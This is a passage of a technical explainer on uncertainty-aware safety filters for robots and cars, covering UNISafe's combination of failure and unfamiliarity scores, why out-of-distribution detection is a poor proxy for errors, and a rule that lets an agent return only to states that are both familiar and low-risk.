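A safety critic trained without examples of a certain kind of accident can rate that accident as safe. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model, a network that predicts how camera images will change, on data from a simulated car that never entered one forbidden zone. When they used the model to predict what would happen if the car drove into the zone, the predicted car jumped to a safe place elsewhere on the map. A critic trained on such predictions would rate driving into the zone as safe.

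Their filter, UNISafe, treats known failures and unfamiliar situations as two separate hazards. The world model compresses each image into a short code z. A classifier trained on labeled failures gives a score ℓ(z), which is negative for a known failure. A second score u measures how unreliable the model's latest prediction is. The filter combines them as

ℓ̃ = min{ℓ(z), κ · (ε − u)}

where κ is a positive constant and ε a threshold. The combined score is negative if either hazard is present. The filter then works backward from these states, as in the reachability methods above, to find the states from which the robot can no longer avoid both. If the task policy's next action would lead close to one of them, a fallback policy takes over.

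To compute u, Seo and colleagues train several networks to predict the next code and measure how much they disagree:

u = entropy of the combined prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. If every network predicts that the robot at the edge of the corridor has an even chance of falling, the two terms are equal and u is zero. If one network gives a fall a probability near one and another gives it a probability near zero, u is high. More data would resolve this disagreement, but it wouldn't make the outcome in the first case any less random.

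The threshold ε comes from conformal prediction, which calibrates a cutoff on data held back from training. Suppose there are 99 held-out trajectories. For each, take a value of u that only a small, fixed share of its steps exceed, sort these 99 values, and set ε to the 95th smallest. At least 95 percent of new trajectories from the same source will then have at most that share of their steps flagged. This limits false alarms on familiar data but doesn't ensure that the filter will flag any given share of unfamiliar dangers.

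The main test used a simulated robot arm that had to pull out the middle of three stacked blocks without dropping the top one. Each version of the filter ran from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Unfamiliarity only | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Both | 72% | 20% | 8% |

Each test alone prevents about a quarter to a third of the failures, and together they prevent half. This is good evidence that the two hazards differ, although the version with only the unfamiliarity test was trained only on successful runs, so its world model was different too. With both tests, the arm still failed in a fifth of trials. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a familiar prediction can be wrong, and they assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that nothing unexpected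 disturbs it. That assumption doesn't hold when someone has just pushed the robot into a state outside its training data.

### How well does unfamiliarity predict failure?

A filter based only on unfamiliarity raises false alarms in unfamiliar situations that the system could have handled, and it misses failures in familiar ones. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) study both errors in image classifiers, where anyone can check whether a prediction was right.

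One of their examples is a network that classifies 93.7 percent of ordinary test photos correctly. As they brighten the photos in steps, its accuracy drops to 80.4, then 55.2, then 37.9 percent. Imagine a perfect detector that accepts every ordinary photo and rejects every brightened one, and give it 1,000 of each. The accuracies determine how well it would catch the network's mistakes:

| Brightening | Mistakes caught | Mistakes missed | Correct answers rejected |
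|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 196 | 63 | 804 |
| Moderate | 448 | 63 | 552 |
| Strong | 621 | 63 | 379 |

With slight brightening, the detector misses about a quarter of all mistakes, and four out of five of its alarms are false. With strong brightening it does much better, but more than a third of its alarms are still false. Improving the detector would not change these numbers, because it already separates the two groups of photos perfectly.

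Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors in 54 scenarios, including unknown objects, altered images and deliberate attacks. They concluded that excellent scores for detecting unfamiliar data can give a false impression of safety, and that the best detector of unfamiliar data is not necessarily the best detector of mistakes. Detectors also improved when they removed misclassified images from the data that defined "normal". *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that training sets often contain such images, because classifiers are rarely perfect even on the data they learned from.

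Engineers working on automatic aircraft landing draw the same distinction. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) treats OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for a model's errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the network's internal features include the ones its output depends on, because an image can look normal and produce a confident answer without them.

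However, a classifier's mistakes differ from a robot's failures, since a robot can misjudge a harmless situation or correctly predict that it is about to fall. Seo and colleagues tested the detection of failures more directly with a simulated car, where they knew which states were unsafe. Their log held 1,000 safe trajectories and no failures. This is the best case for an unfamiliarity score, because every failure lies outside the data. Even so, a filter based on the density of predicted states detected only 56 percent of the unsafe states, because the world model tends to turn unfamiliar situations into familiar-looking predictions. The filter detected 87 percent when the density score also took the action into account, and 95 percent with network disagreement. Network disagreement also caused more false alarms about safe states, 7 percent compared with 2.

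The threshold, ε, mattered as much as the score. When Seo and colleagues raised ε by 0.3, the disagreement-based filter detected only 43 percent of the unsafe states. When they lowered it by 0.3, the filter detected 96 percent but wrongly rejected 15 percent of the safe ones.

### Testing whether an estimate can be trusted

The main objection to replacing familiarity with safety is that safety estimates come from the same log. Outside the log, V_c, Q_D and V_h are a network's extrapolations, and they can be badly wrong, as the car that jumped out of the forbidden zone shows. A method that steers toward the lowest estimated risk may therefore lead the agent to the states where the estimate is most wrong.

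Familiarity can't show that a state is safe, but it can help show whether the risk estimate has evidence behind it. The two tests then have different jobs, and an agent should return to a state s′ only if

u(s′) ≤ ε and risk(s′) ≤ δ

where u is a measure of unfamiliarity and δ the highest acceptable probability of failure. Here is how the rule works in the corridor example, with an empty side room added that the log doesn't cover.

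| Place | Covered by the log | Estimated risk of a fall | Return there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | yes | 0 | yes |
| Edge | yes | 0.5 | no |
| Floor | yes | 1 | no |
| Side room | no | unreliable | no |

The agent rejects the side room because it can't tell whether the room is safe, even though it may be. The agent compares value only among places that pass both tests, so parcels at the edge can't make the edge an option if it fails either one.

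This rule needs more coverage than d(s) > 0. An action that fails 1 percent of the time has just under a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 uses without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049), so it takes about 300 failure-free uses to rule out a risk that large with 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a 0.1 percent risk takes about 3,000. The threshold for "familiar" should therefore depend on how small a risk the designer needs to rule out. Even then, the count helps only if the log's conditions still hold and the returning agent will act as the logged one did.

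The route needs to pass the same two tests as the destination, or the robot may cross an open stairwell on its way to a safe corridor. UNISafe tests the route by working backward through every predicted step, whereas checking only the state that the next action leads to covers a single step.

Sometimes no reachable state passes both tests. The agent should then stop or ask a person for help, but stopping has to be safe too. A robot standing on a flat floor can safely stay where it is, but a car in the fast lane or a robot in midstride can't just stop. Getting help takes time, so the agent has to ask before it reaches a dead end. If the car that needs 25 meters to stop is traveling at 20 meters per second and a person needs three seconds to respond, the car has to call for help at least 85 meters before the wall. If it is too late for that, the agent can only follow FISOR's rule for infeasible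 states and take the action with the smallest expected violation, even though the estimate may be poor.
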